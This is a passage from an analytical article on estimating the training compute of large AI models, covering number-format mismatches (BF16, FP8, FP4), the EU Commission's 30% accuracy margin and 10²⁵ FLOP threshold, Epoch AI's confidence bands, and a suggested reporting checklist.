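| Utilisation rate | 30% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Peak (TFLOP/s) | 989 (BF16) | 1,979 (FP8) | 2 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 13 |

The high end is 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the commenter's 10²⁶ is rounded. The high end also contains a precision mismatch. It assumes half of the FP8 peak, or 990 TFLOP/s, which equals an H100's theoretical BF16 peak and is well above published FP8 training speeds. If 50% is meant as a good utilization rate for BF16 and FP8 made the run 1.3 times as fast, the throughput is 643 TFLOP/s and the high end falls to 9.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

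The corrected range spans a factor of 8.7. Uncertainty in GPU-hours contributes a factor of 4, utilisation 1.7 and the number format 1.3. The geometric mean of the two ends falls from 3.9 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the mismatch had probably raised the central estimate by about a quarter. Better evidence on the price Anthropic paid for computing could narrow the range more than identifying the format.

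The high end also looks doubtful because Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and a model from 2024 probably didn't take more. Precision mismatches like this one may partly explain why outsiders overestimated Anthropic's compute, but overestimating the GPU-hours would have the same effect, and McCandlish didn't give a cause.

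The same commenter assumed BF16 for two other closed models. They estimated 10²⁶ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4o, based on 32,000 H100s running for three months at 40% utilisation, and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 3, based on 100,000 H100s over the same period. If both models used FP8 with a speed-up of 1.3, the estimates would be 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 4.0 × 10²⁶.

Public statements about Grok 3 are consistent with either format. A member of xAI's team said it used 10 times as much compute as Grok 2, and Elon Musk said 15 times. If Grok 2 took about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as the commenter guessed, those multiples give 3 × 10²⁶ and 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The commenter also guessed the length of the run, and a run one month longer or shorter would change the estimate by a third.

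Epoch AI can estimate a closed model's training compute without knowing its chips or number format. It fits curves relating benchmark scores to training compute for models whose compute is known, then finds the compute that would match the closed model's scores. The result depends on how efficiently each developer trains, so for leading language models from 2024, Epoch used only comparison models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. The method can serve as a rough check on a hardware-based estimate, though the two aren't always independent. A precision mismatch in some of the comparison models' compute figures would introduce error into the curves and the resulting estimate.

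### The Commission's 30% margin

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published on 18 July 2025, set out how developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU should estimate compute. Providers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives an estimate accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training ends. Providers must document their method, their assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

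A provider can't apply a discount for FP8 or FP4, because all operations must count equally. The hardware formula leaves the number format of the peak open and is almost as vague about the utilisation rate, which it describes only as the "average percentage of GPU utilisation". A provider could take this to mean the busy time shown by a monitoring tool, which would greatly inflate the estimate. MFU is the better choice, partly because it excludes recomputation, which the Commission doesn't require providers to count.

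Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, that figure can be up to 43% above the true value but only 23% below it. The next table applies the margin to the run of 6 million H100-hours, assuming that the run would reach 40% utilisation in BF16 and that FP8 would make it 1.3 times as fast.

| Actual format | Peak and rate in the report | Reported (FLOP) | Actual (FLOP) | Actual compared with reported |
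|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | FP8 peak, 40% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 50% lower |
| FP8 | FP8 peak, 40% | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 35% lower |
| FP8 | BF16 peak, 40% | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 30% higher |
| FP8 | BF16 peak, 26% | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 100% higher |

A twofold error exceeds the margin in either direction. The last row is the most serious case for a regulator because the provider applies a correct FP8 rate to the BF16 peak and reports compute of little more than half the threshold for a model that exceeds it. Using the BF16 peak with a BF16 rate for an FP8 run produces an error at the limit of the margin, leaving no room for any other mistake.

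Not knowing the format wouldn't by itself put the estimate outside the margin, because the weighted average of 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is within 13% of both the BF16 estimate and the adjusted FP8 estimate. An outsider usually can't meet the margin anyway, because the utilisation rate is also uncertain. But a provider knows both the format and the measured speed, so it should be able to meet the margin.

The compute counted towards the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold can include phases that ran in other number formats. The Commission asks providers to count the compute used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including samples they discard. If a model with 40 billion active parameters generates 10 trillion tokens and the provider keeps a tenth of them, all 10 trillion count. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that adds 8 × 10²³ FLOP.

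For a phase that involves generation, counting operations is safer than using GPU-hours, because generation often runs in a narrower format and at much lower utilisation than training. When the format changes during training itself, Erben and colleagues advise using the right precision for each phase. The Commission's formula can accommodate this, because providers can already use it to calculate compute for separate periods and add the results.

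The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Erben and colleagues note that providers' technical documentation must cover the computational resources used for training, so the AI Office can ask to see how a provider arrived at its figure.

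More developers may soon need to make this calculation carefully. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. There is also no clear sign that the guidelines have been revised. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates them 18 July 2026, but this is probably a mistake, since they were published exactly a year earlier.

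A model's status can still change if its compute estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The provider of a model above the threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate models below it. But an estimate that is too high could lead a provider to notify the Commission unnecessarily, and one that is too low could delay safety evaluations and security measures.

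### Epoch AI's wider bands

Databases of AI models tolerate much larger errors. Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label that stands for a 90% interval:

| Label | Possible error in either direction | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reported everything, or only the utilisation rate is a guess |
| Likely | 10 times | The format and the use of Tensor Cores are also unknown, as with MedBERT |
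| Speculative | 31 times | The hardware and training time are largely guesses, as with GPT-4 |

A twofold error exceeds the Commission's margin but is well within the "Confident" band. For an estimate of 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that band runs from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 2.9 × 10²⁵, so the label doesn't help determine whether a model is above 10²⁵. The label also covers parameters and dataset size, and reflects whichever of the three is least certain, so a "Likely" entry may have a fairly precise compute figure.

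Epoch's bands suit its main use for the data, studying trends across many orders of magnitude. Erben and colleagues argue similarly that overestimating a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP as 4 × 10²⁵ matters little for regulation when thresholds are a factor of ten apart. That is true for a model already well above a threshold, but the same error changes the provider's legal duties if the model is just below one.

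Cross-checks by a regulator might not catch the error either. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap of more than a factor of ten between a provider's hardware-based estimate and its analytic count as evidence of non-compliance. Even on Nvidia's Rubin, confusing BF16 with FP4 changes the peak by a factor of only 8.8, which on its own is below that threshold. Since the two methods typically differ by a factor of 1.4, a regulator could ask for an explanation at a smaller gap, such as a factor of 2, without treating it as proof of non-compliance.

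### Using the peak of the smallest format

When a GPU runs several models at once, Erben and colleagues advise multiplying the combined utilisation by the peak throughput of the smallest format in use. This may overestimate compute, but they accept that because the threshold is meant to catch potentially risky models. They expect such sharing to be rare when training the largest models, because it complicates memory management.

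There is a good case for erring toward the higher estimate. An underestimate can let a provider avoid evaluations and security duties, while a provider can correct an overestimate with better records. The rule also prevents a provider from lowering its reported compute by claiming, without evidence, that most of the work used 16-bit formats.

The overestimate can be large, though. Suppose an H100's Tensor Cores are busy 40% of the time, and three-quarters of that time goes to BF16 training and a quarter to FP8 inference on a second model. Training then runs at 0.40 × 0.75 × 989 ≈ 297 TFLOP/s. The rule gives 0.40 × 1,979 ≈ 792 TFLOP/s, or 2.7 times as much, because it applies the FP8 peak to all the work and counts the inference as training. The error grows with each generation of chips, even if the training doesn't change. If the inference were in FP4, the estimate would be 5.3 times the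 true rate on a B200 and nearly 12 times on a Rubin GPU.

The rule works better as a screening test. If the estimate is below the threshold even when it uses the peak throughput of the smallest format, the regulator doesn't need to know more about the format. On H100s at 40% utilisation, every run of less than 3.5 million GPU-hours would pass this test. For longer runs, the regulator should ask for the achieved throughput or for separate logs of training and other work before relying on the estimate.

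A regulator would also get an upper limit from cloud companies, which know how many chips a customer rented and for how long. Erben and colleagues propose multiplying the chips' total theoretical peak performance by the rental time and an assumed utilisation rate. The regulator also has to choose a number format for that peak, and the smallest one the chips support is the right choice if the result is meant as an upper limit.

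This reasoning doesn't apply to a best estimate for an ordinary run in an unknown format. For the run of 6 million H100-hours, the smallest-format rule gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above both likely values. Anyone who publishes this figure should label it as an upper limit and give the best estimate beside it.

### What to include in a report

The number format is easy to leave out. Erben and colleagues list "employed numerical precision" among the details a provider should have ready when notifying the Commission, but they don't name it in their separate checklist of required documentation, which covers utilisation rates, cluster specifications and assumptions.

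The next table lists what a report should contain, with the run of 6 million H100-hours as an example.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Training phases covered | Pre-training only |
| Chip version and GPU-hours | H100 SXM, 6 million hours |
| Number format, with the evidence for it | Undisclosed; BF16 and FP8 equally likely, based on industry adoption |
| Dense peak in each possible format | 989 TFLOP/s in BF16, 1,979 in FP8 |
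| Utilisation rate, how it was measured, and its peak | Assumed MFU of 40% (30–50%) of the BF16 peak |
| Speed-up assumed for the lower format | 1.3 (1.0–1.5) |
| Throughput per GPU | 396 TFLOP/s in BF16, 514 in FP8 |
| Counting rules | A multiply-add counts as two operations; recomputation excluded; no discount for FP8 |
| Analytic count | Not possible, because the developer hasn't disclosed the tokens |
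| Result for each format | 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in BF16, 1.1 × 10²⁵ in FP8 |
| Combined estimate and range | 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵) |
| Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP | About 50% |

If the estimate for a mixed-precision run uses a blended peak, the report should also give the share of operations in each format. The separate BF16 and FP8 results are worth keeping alongside any combined figure, because a reader who later learns the format can pick the right one without redoing the calculation.

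If a database entry or news article has room for only one sentence, the estimate for this run could read, "Training used about 10²⁵ FLOP (6.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.6 × 10²⁵), based on 6 million H100-hours at 30–50% of the BF16 peak, or up to 1.5 times that speed if the developer used FP8."
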